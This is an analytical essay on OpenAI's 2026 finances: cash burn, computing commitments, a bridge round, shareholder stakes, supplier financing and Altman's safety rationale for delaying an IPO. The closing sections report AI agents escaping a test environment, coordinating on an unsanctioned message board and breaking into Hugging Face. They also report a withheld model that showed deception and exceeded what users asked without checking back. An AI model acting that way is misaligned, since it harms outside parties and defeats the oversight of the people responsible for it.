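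Profit was the weakest part of the case in September. Investors could see that OpenAI's revenue was growing and that others were paying a great deal for Anthropic, but they had no example of an AI company with a margin near 25%. OpenAI was losing $1.35 on each dollar of revenue and would have to start keeping 25 cents after tax.

Anthropic's filing, published in October, made such an improvement a little more believable. Computing is by far Anthropic's largest expense, and it fell from over 250% of quarterly revenue to 48% as the business grew. OpenAI could reach a good margin within five years if its costs followed the same path. But Anthropic still made a small operating loss in the third quarter, and its prices may fall further now that Google and the makers of open models are undercutting it. The filing is evidence that losses can shrink quickly, but not that either company will keep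 a quarter of its revenue as profit.

Another objection is that the market may be too small. Damodaran puts total revenue from AI products so far at between $250 billion and $300 billion, against $4 trillion to $5 trillion spent on infrastructure. OpenAI alone would need well over one and a half times that revenue in a single year. If AI replaces a large amount of paid work, a market of several trillion dollars is quite possible. But after this autumn, it is harder to believe that OpenAI could get a large share of it at a good margin while Anthropic and Google sell much the same thing.

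Ludovic Phalippou (2026), a finance professor who studies private investments, argues in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics, and that nobody can forecast decades of cash flows for a company whose main product is only a few years old. The table above supports his point, since plausible inputs give results from 35% to 77%. But a calculation that starts from the price only shows what a buyer has to believe to justify it, not what OpenAI is worth. Phalippou accepts something similar in private equity, where a buyer sets a holding period and a target return and works out the highest price consistent with them, though he would also want a business plan with testable assumptions.

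In October, Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion, within a few per cent of its IPO price. 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) reports that his estimate assumes revenue of almost $1 trillion by 2036 and an operating margin above 27%. His forecasts for 2036 revenue ranged from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best. The valuation OpenAI sought in September was slightly higher than his estimate for Anthropic, though OpenAI had three fifths of Anthropic's revenue and much larger losses.

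By early December, Damodaran was calling Anthropic's valuation, which was well above his own estimate, absurd. He predicted that it would fall unless the costs of training and running the company's models came down. He also said that OpenAI would find it very difficult to go public even at $1 trillion.

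## Cash spending, computing commitments and the bridge round

OpenAI closed its $122 billion round at the end of March and was discussing another by mid-September. In between, its spending rose far above plan. It now expects to burn about $45 billion of cash in 2026, roughly 80% more than it forecast early in the year, and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). But OpenAI still had more than $100 billion at the end of September, so the overspending alone doesn't explain why it wanted more.

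### Operating loss, cash burn and commitments

An operating loss is the amount by which a company's operating costs exceed its revenue. Some of those costs involve no cash payment, such as shares given to staff. Cash burn is cash paid out minus cash received. Computing commitments are contracts to buy chips, data-centre capacity or cloud services in future years, so most of that money has not yet been spent.

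| Measure | Latest figure | Period | First source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | FT, 1 December |
| Cash burn | About $45 billion | Forecast for 2026 | The Information, 1 December |
| Computing commitments | About $665 billion | Several future years | The Information, June |

The operating loss is the best-supported figure. In November the Wall Street Journal saw documents that put OpenAI's adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion for the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The adjusted figure excludes staff pay in shares, which came to $2.6 billion according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Adding that pay gives $13.5 billion, the figure the FT published three weeks later. The FT noted that OpenAI had lost more in that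 quarter than Anthropic had in its whole existence, according to Dina. But OpenAI's adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third.

The $45 billion cash burn figure comes from unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's finances. It is a forecast, but with a month of the year left, OpenAI has already spent most of the money. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter. That leaves about $41 billion for the other three quarters, an average of nearly $14 billion each. Most of the spending is on computing, but OpenAI is also developing consumer devices and its own chip, called Jalapeño.

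OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts seen by Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts the loss at $21 billion. The two figures are compatible. Spending of $34 billion minus revenue of $13 billion is $21 billion, so TechSpot's figure is evidently the operating loss. The other $17.5 billion must come from items outside normal operations, such as changes in the estimated value of investors' claims on the company, which often involve no cash. 金融界 puts that year's cash burn at only $8 billion, but a company's loss can be several times its cash burn.

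In 2026 OpenAI's cash burn seems to have overtaken its losses. Since April the company has burned an average of nearly $14 billion a quarter, more than its adjusted loss in either of the two quarters with published figures. The gap may come from paying suppliers in advance or buying equipment, which reduces cash immediately but adds to the loss only gradually.

### Which computing sums are binding

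The $665 billion figure comes from The Information, which reviewed OpenAI's financial statements. Deutscher dates the report to July, but *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) covered it on 22 June. Most of the money is for renting data centres and chips long-term from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and others.

These commitments don't count as debt. On 31 March OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities, and it had spent $46 million on buildings and equipment in the quarter. Dina calls this balance sheet "suspiciously clean", but the accounting is fairly ordinary, because a company normally records a bill for computing services only as it receives them. A reader who looks only at OpenAI's debt could therefore miss that it has promised suppliers about 13 times its present annualised revenue.

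OpenAI's purchase commitments are contracts, so it can't simply drop them. How firmly they bind the company depends on terms that aren't public, such as the penalty for cancelling and what happens if a supplier delivers late. Published accounts of the $665 billion don't include a yearly breakdown.

Other large figures in the press are plans, which OpenAI can change. In February it told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July presentation put computing and infrastructure at $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan warns that the categories may differ, so some of the increase may not be real. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) describes a third figure, $750 billion by 2030, as "commitments", but 金融界 describes it as planned spending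 from a forecast OpenAI gave investors earlier in the year. 金融界 is more likely to be right, since The Information's review of the accounts had found a smaller sum under contract.

The July presentation also forecast that OpenAI would burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, less than the $305 billion it had projected in May. Stan attributes the lower burn, despite higher computing spending, to partners financing much of the construction. That helps in the early years, when a partner pays for a building and OpenAI pays rent later. But OpenAI still has to pay the rent, so the plan also needs a great deal of revenue. OpenAI expects $35 billion this year and $105 billion next year, and the July presentation forecast $350 billion for 2030. If revenue grows at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it would total about $880 billion over the five years, barely more than the $856 billion for computing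 and infrastructure. Nearly all revenue would go to computing, and new money from investors and lenders would have to cover most of the other costs.

### How much of the March money has arrived

Of the $122 billion, $35 billion from Amazon depended on an IPO or a technological milestone. The other $87 billion had no such reported condition, though investors may have agreed to pay some of it in instalments.

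A rough calculation suggests that most of the $87 billion had arrived by the end of September. OpenAI raised $40 billion in its 2025 round and burned $8 billion that year. If investors had paid in full by December, it started 2026 with about $32 billion plus any earlier savings. Adding the $87 billion and subtracting the $7 billion it spent on employees' shares in August gives $112 billion, before subtracting the cash it burned from January to September. 金融界 reports that OpenAI had over $100 billion of cash at the end of September. It could hardly have had that much without most of the $87 billion, unless it had borrowed or had unusually large savings.

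OpenAI gave the Wall Street Journal a higher figure, more than $130 billion "on its balance sheet" at the end of September, according to Radar Digital. A source familiar with the company's finances also gave Forlini a figure of $130 billion. If all of that were cash, it would be at least $18 billion more than the calculated amount. The phrase "on its balance sheet" could include other assets, or Amazon may have paid some of its conditional money early because OpenAI reached the milestone.

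The condition on Amazon's money probably mattered a good deal in September. Once OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026, it could no longer count on the $35 billion that year unless it reached the milestone. It also gave up the proceeds of the IPO, from which it had once considered raising at least $60 billion. Its first target for the new round, at least $30 billion, was close to the Amazon money it had put off. The similarity may be a coincidence, but a need to replace that money would explain why a company with so much committed capital went back to investors after six months.

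### How long the new money would last

A bridge round is meant to fund a company until a later event, usually one that will bring in much more money. The Straits Times reported that Bloomberg's sources used the term for OpenAI's round in September and said it would provide capital in place of an IPO. Many start-ups arrange a bridge as a loan that later converts into shares. OpenAI is selling shares at a fixed valuation, so its new investors take the risk that the IPO price will be lower.

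The time a company can keep going on its cash is called its runway:

runway in months = cash ÷ monthly cash burn

OpenAI's cash burn has been uneven, so the monthly figure depends heavily on the period used. A burn of $45 billion a year averages $3.75 billion a month, and the forecast for 2027 averages $3.33 billion a month. The pace in the second half of 2026 may have been much higher, at about $6.3 billion a month since July if OpenAI burned as little in the second quarter as in the first.

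| Cash | At $45 billion a year | At $40 billion a year | At $6.3 billion a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 billion (received) | 3 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| $20 billion (reduced target) | 5 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| $30 billion (first target) | 8 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| $100 billion (cash in September, lower figure) | 27 months | 30 months | 16 months |

The first three rows fit the claim by one of Bloomberg's sources that the money could let OpenAI delay its listing by one or two quarters. They also fit OpenAI's current hope of listing in the first half of 2027.

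The last row makes this explanation less convincing. Even at the fastest spending rate, OpenAI's existing cash would last until early 2028, well past the planned IPO. It could have delayed the listing by two quarters without raising money. The source may have meant only that OpenAI wanted to replace the cash it would spend during the delay.

OpenAI could run short of cash later. If it had $100 billion at the end of September and burned $15 billion in the fourth quarter and $40 billion in 2027, it would end 2027 with $45 billion. If the five-year forecast of $278 billion in cash burn still holds, it would burn another $193 billion from 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year. At that rate, its cash would run out around September 2028. Raising the full $20 billion would postpone that date by less than four months.

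These dates depend on revenue that OpenAI may not get. If its 2027 revenue were 20% below the $105 billion it expects and its costs stayed the same, it would burn an extra $21 billion, as much as the entire new round. Its annualised revenue was already about 20% below the internal projection in November.

### Did OpenAI need the money?

Another reading of the round is that OpenAI had plenty of cash and accepted a good offer. One of Bloomberg's sources said that investors were leading the demand. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) quotes an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI felt no pressure to go public and gave safety as the reason for waiting. The runway calculation supports this reading, at least for the next year. Companies generally get better terms when they raise money before they run short, and in September OpenAI had just had its best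 quarter.

The most relevant statement from Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggests that cash was a concern. She reportedly said that the company needed to stabilise its financial runway before pursuing an IPO, given its large computing obligations. However, *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) takes this remark from the research firm Zacks, which was quoting Reuters. The article appeared in June, and Friar may have made the remark before the March money arrived.

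According to Estrada, Friar talked about enterprise revenue growth, not cash, at a Goldman Sachs conference on 8 September, a week before news of the round. On 3 December she said that OpenAI earns revenue to fund its development of AI, according to 虎嗅网. By that description, OpenAI will spend whatever it takes in, so it would want more money even with a large bank balance. None of these remarks shows whether OpenAI needed this round.

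OpenAI's behaviour since September is better evidence that it wants the money. A company that was only taking advantage of eager investors could have stopped when they became less eager, but OpenAI lowered its terms and kept selling. It may have continued partly to avoid the embarrassment of abandoning a round the press had followed for weeks, but that alone probably doesn't explain why it accepted a valuation $150 billion below its target.

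The most likely explanation is that OpenAI didn't need the money to reach an IPO in 2027 but wanted a reserve in case the IPO slipped again or revenue was lower than expected. A reserve also helps in negotiations with suppliers, who are building data centres in reliance on OpenAI's promise to pay for them. An IPO would have provided a far larger reserve. Anthropic received $91.6 billion from its share offering and another $26 billion from a private sale alongside it, according to Radar Digital, almost six times what OpenAI is still trying to raise.

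### Borrowing instead of selling shares

OpenAI could also borrow. A loan would leave shareholders with the same percentage of the company, and the lender would get no part of any later rise in its value. But OpenAI would have to pay interest and repay the loan on a fixed date, whether or not it had gone public by then.

OpenAI has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, according to an FT article summarised by Dina. At a hypothetical interest rate of 10%, if OpenAI borrowed $20 billion for two years, it would owe $24.2 billion at the end. If it instead sold $20 billion of shares at its present valuation, the buyers would own 1.6% of the company. That stake would be worth $24.2 billion if OpenAI were worth about $1.54 trillion two years later (ignoring any further share sales).

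At that interest rate, managers who were sure that OpenAI was already worth $1.5 trillion and still growing should have preferred the loan. Selling shares made more financial sense if they feared that it would go public at $1 trillion, because the buyers' stake would then be worth only $16 billion. OpenAI's decision to sell shares at $1.25 trillion is therefore a weak sign that it was less confident than its asking price implied. The sign is weak because lenders may have wanted much more than 10%, or refused to lend $20 billion to a company that was losing more than that every two quarters. OpenAI may also be saving its capacity to borrow for data centres, since it plans to fund its growth partly with debt.

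Meanwhile, other companies borrow on OpenAI's behalf. Oracle has taken on heavy debt to fulfil a computing contract with OpenAI worth about $300 billion, 虎嗅网 reports. Nvidia, which is also a shareholder, has guaranteed up to $105 billion for a data-centre project in Ohio that OpenAI is renting, which gets OpenAI better terms than it could get alone. OpenAI had no debt in March, but these arrangements allowed it to plan to use buildings and chips worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

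This kind of borrowing became harder in the autumn. A $500 billion plan to finance AI infrastructure, which Nvidia and six financial firms announced in August, had made no investments by 19 November. On 25 November the rating agency S&P put Nvidia's credit rating on watch for a possible downgrade. On 4 December the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record as worries about OpenAI's finances grew. Oracle says it has all the funding it needs for the contract.

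## Who owns OpenAI and what a higher price does for them

Most of the gain from a higher share price goes to existing shareholders who put no money into the new round. At a $1.25 trillion valuation, existing shares were worth almost $400 billion more than at the March price, while the new investors had paid $11 billion.

### Ownership without control

Someone who owns 1% of OpenAI's shares gets 1% of whatever the company turns out to be worth, apart from any special rights. In most companies, shares also carry the votes that elect directors, so whoever owns most of the shares controls the company. At OpenAI, the Foundation alone appoints the directors, however many shares it owns. When the reorganisation took effect in October 2025, Microsoft owned slightly more of the business than the Foundation did but couldn't appoint any directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI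 restructure* describes agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that also let the Foundation veto the release of new models.

A funding round doesn't change these powers, whatever the price, unless the Foundation agrees to give some up, and nobody has reported that it has. Investors can still influence OpenAI without appointing directors. Amazon, for example, made $35 billion partly conditional on an IPO, and OpenAI has to consider what buyers think because it expects to sell more shares next year.

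### The size of each stake

According to OpenAI, in October 2025 the Foundation owned 26% of the business, Microsoft owned about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%. At the $500 billion valuation of the time, Microsoft's stake was worth around $135 billion, Fortune (2025) reported, and the Foundation's about $130 billion.

The March 2026 round diluted every shareholder who didn't buy enough new shares to keep the same percentage of the company. A few days after it closed, a table spread online that was supposedly OpenAI's confidential shareholder list, though Parameter notes that someone seems to have compiled it from public information. The table gave Microsoft 26.79%, the Foundation 25.8%, SoftBank 11.66%, Amazon 4.66%, Nvidia 3.47% and employees about 20%, according to Longport's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure*.

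The table's first two figures can't be right for OpenAI after the round. New investors were getting 14.3% of the company, so Microsoft would have had to buy about $33 billion of shares to stay at 27%, but Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank left only $12 billion of the round for other investors. The table's figure of $228.3 billion for Microsoft's stake apparently comes from multiplying its old percentage by the new valuation, and is about $30 billion too high. Microsoft's accounts for the quarter ending on 31 March still give a stake of approximately 27%, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), but much of the new money hadn't arrived by then.

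The percentages below are therefore estimates, calculated by applying the March dilution to the October stakes and assuming that investors eventually pay the whole $122 billion.

| Owner | Stake after the March round | At $852 billion | At $1.25 trillion | At $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 22.3% | $190 billion | $278 billion | $334 billion |
| Microsoft | 23.1% | $197 billion | $289 billion | $347 billion |
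| SoftBank | 12.9% | $110 billion | $161 billion | $193 billion |
| Amazon | 5.9% | $50 billion | $73 billion | $88 billion |
| Nvidia | 3.5% | $30 billion | $44 billion | $53 billion |
| Employees and other investors | 32.3% | $275 billion | $404 billion | $485 billion |

Quartz (2026) reported that SoftBank's OpenAI holding was worth $79.6 billion at the end of March. Adding the $30 billion SoftBank had promised gives $109.6 billion, or 12.9% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. In *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), SoftBank also said it expected a stake of approximately 13%.

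Microsoft may own a little more than the table shows, because it bought some shares in March. If Amazon never invests its conditional $35 billion, the Foundation's stake would be 23.2% and Microsoft's 24.1%. If employees own about 20%, their shares are worth around $250 billion at the November price. Altman owns no shares, according to Parameter.

The new round itself hardly alters these percentages. Selling $20 billion of shares at $1.25 trillion would take the Foundation from 22.3% to 21.9%.

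The last column has become more hypothetical since September. In a television interview in November, Friar confirmed that $1.25 trillion was a pre-money valuation. She also said that the $1.5 trillion figure came from a media report, not from OpenAI, according to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Her denial has to be weighed against the New York Times's sources and the two investors who spoke to Reuters. She had a reason to deny the figure, because a cut from $1.4 trillion looks better than one from $1.5 trillion, but the investors had reasons to exaggerate.

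Whoever is right, the price affected the value of existing owners' stakes far more than it affected OpenAI's cash. The $250 billion difference between the two valuations was worth about $56 billion to the Foundation, $58 billion to Microsoft and $32 billion to SoftBank. Microsoft's $58 billion was only about 1.5% of its own stock-market value of $3.94 trillion.

### The Foundation's shares and its warrant

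In its tax filing for 2025, the Foundation valued its interest in OpenAI at $167 billion, making it the largest charity in the United States by assets. It had begun that year with about $14 million. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times, divides the total into $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to more shares.

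The Foundation can spend very little of this. It gave away about $41 million in 2025. Over the past eight months it has approved $1 billion of grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced the Foundation's first large commitment, $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

If the Foundation paid for that commitment by selling shares, it would sell 13% of its holding at the March price, 9% at a $1.25 trillion valuation or 7.5% at $1.5 trillion. A higher price would leave it with more shares for later grants. Selling shares wouldn't affect its right to appoint directors.

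The Foundation's rights to further shares come from a warrant, a contract that lets its owner buy shares at a price fixed in advance. The Foundation receives shares only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold when the warrant expires after 15 years, in about October 2040. The further the price is above that threshold, the more shares it receives.

Suppose the share price was $10 in October 2025, the threshold is $100 and the warrant covers a billion shares. (OpenAI's public description doesn't include the real numbers.) If the price is $125 at the end, the right to buy at $100 is worth $25 a share, or $25 billion in total. OpenAI could settle the warrant by handing over 200 million shares. At $200, the right would be worth $100 billion, or 500 million shares, and at $99 it would be worth nothing.

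The condition depends on OpenAI's share price, although Taylor calls it a "valuation milestone". OpenAI can raise its valuation just by selling more shares, but that wouldn't bring the warrant any closer to paying out. With its 2025 share count, OpenAI would need a valuation of $5 trillion to meet the condition, and it would need a higher one if it had more shares.

The share price at a $1.25 trillion valuation is about 2.1 times the October 2025 price, if OpenAI issued few shares between then and February. It would now have to rise by about 12% a year to reach the threshold, or by 10% a year if it started from $1.5 trillion. A round at $1.5 trillion this autumn wouldn't itself earn the Foundation any extra shares, because only the price at expiry counts. The $26.8 billion in the tax filing is presumably an estimate of what the chance of a payout is worth, and a new round could change that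 estimate without changing the contract.

### What employees can sell

Employees probably couldn't sell shares in the first part of this round. Ehsan reports that the $11 billion was new money that went into OpenAI's own accounts, and OpenAI handled staff sales separately in October 2025 and this August. It could still arrange another staff sale at the new price, or include one in a later part of the round.

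In August, OpenAI paid employees almost $7 billion for their shares at the March price. Three months later, new investors paid 47% more per share, a price at which the employees' shares would have sold for about $10 billion. The difference went to everyone who still owned OpenAI shares.

OpenAI bought back about 0.8% of its shares in August and sold about 0.9% in November. If it cancelled the shares it bought, its owners held almost the same percentages after the first tranche as before the summer, and the company had roughly $4 billion more cash.

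A higher price also lets OpenAI pay staff with a smaller share of the company. It gave employees $2.6 billion of stock in the third quarter, a rate of $10.4 billion a year. That equals 0.83% of the company at a $1.25 trillion valuation and 0.69% at $1.5 trillion. But a new employee would rather receive shares at a low price that later rises. Staff who receive shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation will lose money if OpenAI lists for less.

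### SoftBank's profits and Microsoft's

SoftBank and Microsoft record their OpenAI shares differently, so the same funding round can greatly change one company's profit and barely change the other's.

SoftBank estimates the fair value of its OpenAI shares every quarter and counts any change as a gain or loss. In the year to March 2026, SoftBank's second Vision Fund gained $42.1 billion on OpenAI, according to Quartz, while the whole Vision Fund business gained only about $46 billion. Each extra $100 billion on OpenAI's pre-money valuation is worth about $13 billion to SoftBank. The rise from $852 billion to $1.25 trillion is therefore worth about $51 billion to SoftBank, and a rise to $1.5 trillion would have been worth about $83 billion. Accountants don't have to accept the headline price, but they would find it hard to ignore a recent sale to outside investors.

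SoftBank therefore had much more to gain from the round's price than from the shares it would buy. It was reportedly discussing an investment of several hundred million dollars, which would be a cheap way to support a price that would add $51 billion to the value of its other shares. There would be more reason to suspect this motive if SoftBank had set the price, but reports named UAE investors and Coatue as the round's leaders.

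SoftBank had another reason to buy little. It was paying its $30 billion from the March round in three equal installments, and the last $10 billion was due on 1 October, still at the March price. That payment bought shares worth $14.7 billion at the price others paid five weeks later. Few investors would buy many more shares at the higher price so soon after buying at the lower one.

OpenAI's price also affects how much SoftBank can borrow. SoftBank planned to fund its March investment with bridge loans at first, then replace them using existing assets and other financing. In normal times, it aims to keep its net debt below 25% of the value of its holdings. If those holdings were worth $200 billion, the limit on net debt would be $50 billion. A $51 billion gain on OpenAI would raise the limit to about $63 billion, even though SoftBank had received no cash. A fall in OpenAI's price would lower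 the limit, and SoftBank might then have to sell assets or repay loans while other investors were also selling.

SoftBank announced that its preferred shares from the March round will convert automatically into ordinary shares when OpenAI lists. This is a reason to think that special rights didn't greatly inflate the round's headline valuation.

Microsoft uses the equity method to account for its OpenAI stake, recording a portion of OpenAI's profits and losses based on the percentage it owns, so a rise in OpenAI's share price adds nothing directly to Microsoft's profit. Microsoft lost $3.09 billion on its OpenAI investments in the third quarter of 2025 but had a net gain of $207 million in the same quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026).

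That gain is probably a dilution gain, since OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the quarter and Microsoft's share of that loss would be about $3 billion. When OpenAI sells shares to someone else, Microsoft owns a smaller percentage of a company that has more cash, and the value of its stake in Microsoft's accounts can rise. Om.co reports that a dilution gain from the 2025 reorganisation accounted for most of the $5.9 billion that Microsoft gained on OpenAI in the nine months to March.

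Suppose OpenAI has net assets of $100 billion and Microsoft owns 23%, recorded at $23 billion. OpenAI then sells $20 billion of new shares at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion. Microsoft's stake falls to 22.64%, but net assets rise to $120 billion, so the stake is now recorded at $27.17 billion, a gain of $4.17 billion. At a pre-money valuation of $1.5 trillion, the gain would be $4.24 billion.

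The extra $250 billion in valuation would therefore add only about $70 million to Microsoft's profit. Ehsan is right that a lower price reduces Microsoft's gains, but only slightly. The amount OpenAI raises matters far more, so the cut in the target from $30 billion to $20 billion probably reduced Microsoft's accounting gain by about $2 billion.

### One dollar through a circular deal

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. Nvidia's investment in OpenAI can work this way even though OpenAI mostly rents its chips from cloud companies. In the example below, Nvidia buys $1 of OpenAI shares, and OpenAI pays the dollar to a cloud company for computing. The amounts in the third and fourth rows are invented.

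| Step | Effect on Nvidia's cash |
|---|---|
| Nvidia buys OpenAI shares | −$1.00 |
| OpenAI pays a cloud company for computing | None |
| The cloud company buys Nvidia chips | +$0.60 |
| Nvidia pays to have the chips made | −$0.20 |
| Total | −$0.60 |

Nvidia reports 60 cents of revenue and 40 cents of profit, and it owns shares that cost $1. Its cash has fallen by only 60 cents, so it breaks even if the shares are worth 40% less than it paid. For shares bought at the March price, that would mean a valuation of about $511 billion. At that valuation, a pension fund that paid the same price would have lost 40% of its investment.

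The example assumes that OpenAI wouldn't have rented the computing without Nvidia's dollar. If another investor would have supplied the money, Nvidia would have sold the chips anyway, and its investment would have to pay off without counting those sales. It isn't obvious who else would have put in as much as Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank did in March. So the investment probably produced some extra sales, but nobody outside the companies can tell how many.

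Suppliers may also accept a high price for reasons unrelated to sales. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) describes the large technology companies' stakes as a hedge in case their own AI work falls behind and a way to counter competitors' deals. By the estimates above, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia together own about a third of OpenAI.

Microsoft, one of OpenAI's suppliers, received $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). OpenAI's own revenue from all its customers that quarter was also about $10 billion.

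Most of that money didn't come from Microsoft, which had put only $11.8 billion into OpenAI by March, over almost seven years. Some came from OpenAI's customers and some from other investors, including Microsoft's competitor Amazon. The real financing is therefore less circular than the example. In 2026, OpenAI expects $35 billion of revenue and a cash burn of $45 billion, so it expects to pay out roughly $80 billion. Nvidia's $30 billion and Amazon's unconditional $15 billion add up to $45 billion, enough to cover that burn.

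### The Bank of England's warning and the case for supplier finance

The Bank of England has warned that AI companies' share prices are so high that they could fall sharply, and that lenders could also lose money because AI investment increasingly depends on borrowing.

Trouble at OpenAI could spread to its owners. If OpenAI could no longer raise money, it would rent less computing, which would reduce Microsoft's cloud revenue and Nvidia's chip sales. The value of their OpenAI shares would fall at the same time. SoftBank would report a loss and be able to borrow less. An investor who owned shares in all three companies to spread risk would still be exposed to OpenAI through each of them.

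The defence is that companies have long financed their customers. Carmakers lend people money to buy cars, and makers of industrial equipment often do the same. A supplier may know a customer's prospects better than a bank does, and the financing lets the customer grow sooner. OpenAI also uses what it rents to run ChatGPT, which Friar told her interviewer had 1.2 billion weekly users, so these aren't sham sales in which two companies pass money back and forth to inflate their revenue.

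Buying shares is safer than lending in one respect. OpenAI doesn't have to repay Nvidia's $30 billion, so it can't default on that money in a bad year. If the shares became worthless, Nvidia would lose its investment, but no bank would be owed that money.

This defence works well for Nvidia's and Amazon's shares taken alone. It works less well when borrowed money pays for the investment, as with SoftBank, or for the data centres that OpenAI has promised to rent, as with Oracle. A carmaker can also repossess and resell the car, whereas an OpenAI shareholder has no such claim. If OpenAI failed, many of the chips would come onto the market just as demand for them fell. This happened to telecoms equipment makers around 2001, when customers they had lent to went bankrupt and used equipment competed with their new products.

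Ordinary supplier finance is also usually a small part of a supplier's business, spread over many customers, but payments from OpenAI make up a ninth of Microsoft's revenue. The Bank therefore has good reason to worry about losses spreading, although each deal may be sensible for the companies that signed it.

The November tranche looks less circular than the March round because neither Nvidia nor Amazon is among the reported buyers, though the possible lease of computing capacity in the UAE would be the exception. Without its suppliers' money, OpenAI had to rely more on investors who would profit only if the shares rose.

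## The argument that staying private protects safety decisions

Altman publicly gave safety as his reason for delaying the IPO. He said OpenAI might soon have to make decisions that cost its shareholders money, and that it could make them more easily as a private company.

### The months before the interviews

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR later found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took part, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported that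 Altman described the break-in as OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman suggested that the leading companies might soon announce a pact to do so.

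### Altman's reasoning

In an interview with Fortune on Friday 11 September, published the next day, Altman said OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He was happy to do the safety work "as a private company", according to Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*. He also told Fortune he would have no problem standing up to investors if OpenAI had to pause or stop development (Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*).

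On 29 September he told Bloomberg Television that OpenAI wanted to make these decisions "without the pressure of being a newly public company", The Straits Times reported. He expected investors to be patient.

Together, the two interviews contain roughly this argument for delaying OpenAI's IPO. Keeping powerful models under control may require OpenAI to withhold products or pause training, which costs shareholders money. A newly listed company is under more pressure to avoid such choices than a private one, and OpenAI's private investors will wait for an IPO.

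The argument also assumes, though Altman didn't say so, that the hardest decisions will come before the listing. OpenAI hopes to list in the first half of 2027, when its models will probably be more capable than they are now. If more capable models require harder decisions, the case for staying private will get stronger each year, and the argument, taken at face value, would rule out any listing.

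Altman told Bloomberg that OpenAI was "adjusting" to a new level of capability and wanted to "get our feet under us". A company might reasonably want to settle its rules for pausing before it sells shares to the public, so that buyers know what they are. But Altman hasn't specified what OpenAI must finish first. He told Fortune only that it would list when the business was ready and the moment in society was right.

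At an event in Abu Dhabi in June 2023, Altman made a version of the argument that set no end date for staying private. He said OpenAI would probably make decisions about superintelligence "that public market investors would view very strangely" (Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now*). OpenAI was then worth less than $30 billion and had no IPO to delay, so Altman didn't invent the safety argument to explain the 2026 delay, though there may have been other reasons for it.

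### What a safety decision can cost

OpenAI made a decision of this kind between the two interviews. On 28 September, it confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Business customers pay the most for that ability.

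OpenAI's own projections give a rough upper limit on the cost. Its annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion in October and November, though it had apparently planned to reach $62.5 billion. If revenue had grown steadily to that level, OpenAI would have earned about $1 billion more over the two months. That is little for a company with over $100 billion in cash. But investors were paying 25 times annualised revenue, and at that multiple the $12.5 billion shortfall in annualised revenue is worth about $310 billion of valuation.

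The withheld model can account for only part of this, because OpenAI was also losing customers to Anthropic and Google. It also still had new products to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. But the calculation shows why shareholders might object to a delay that barely affects the company's bank balance.

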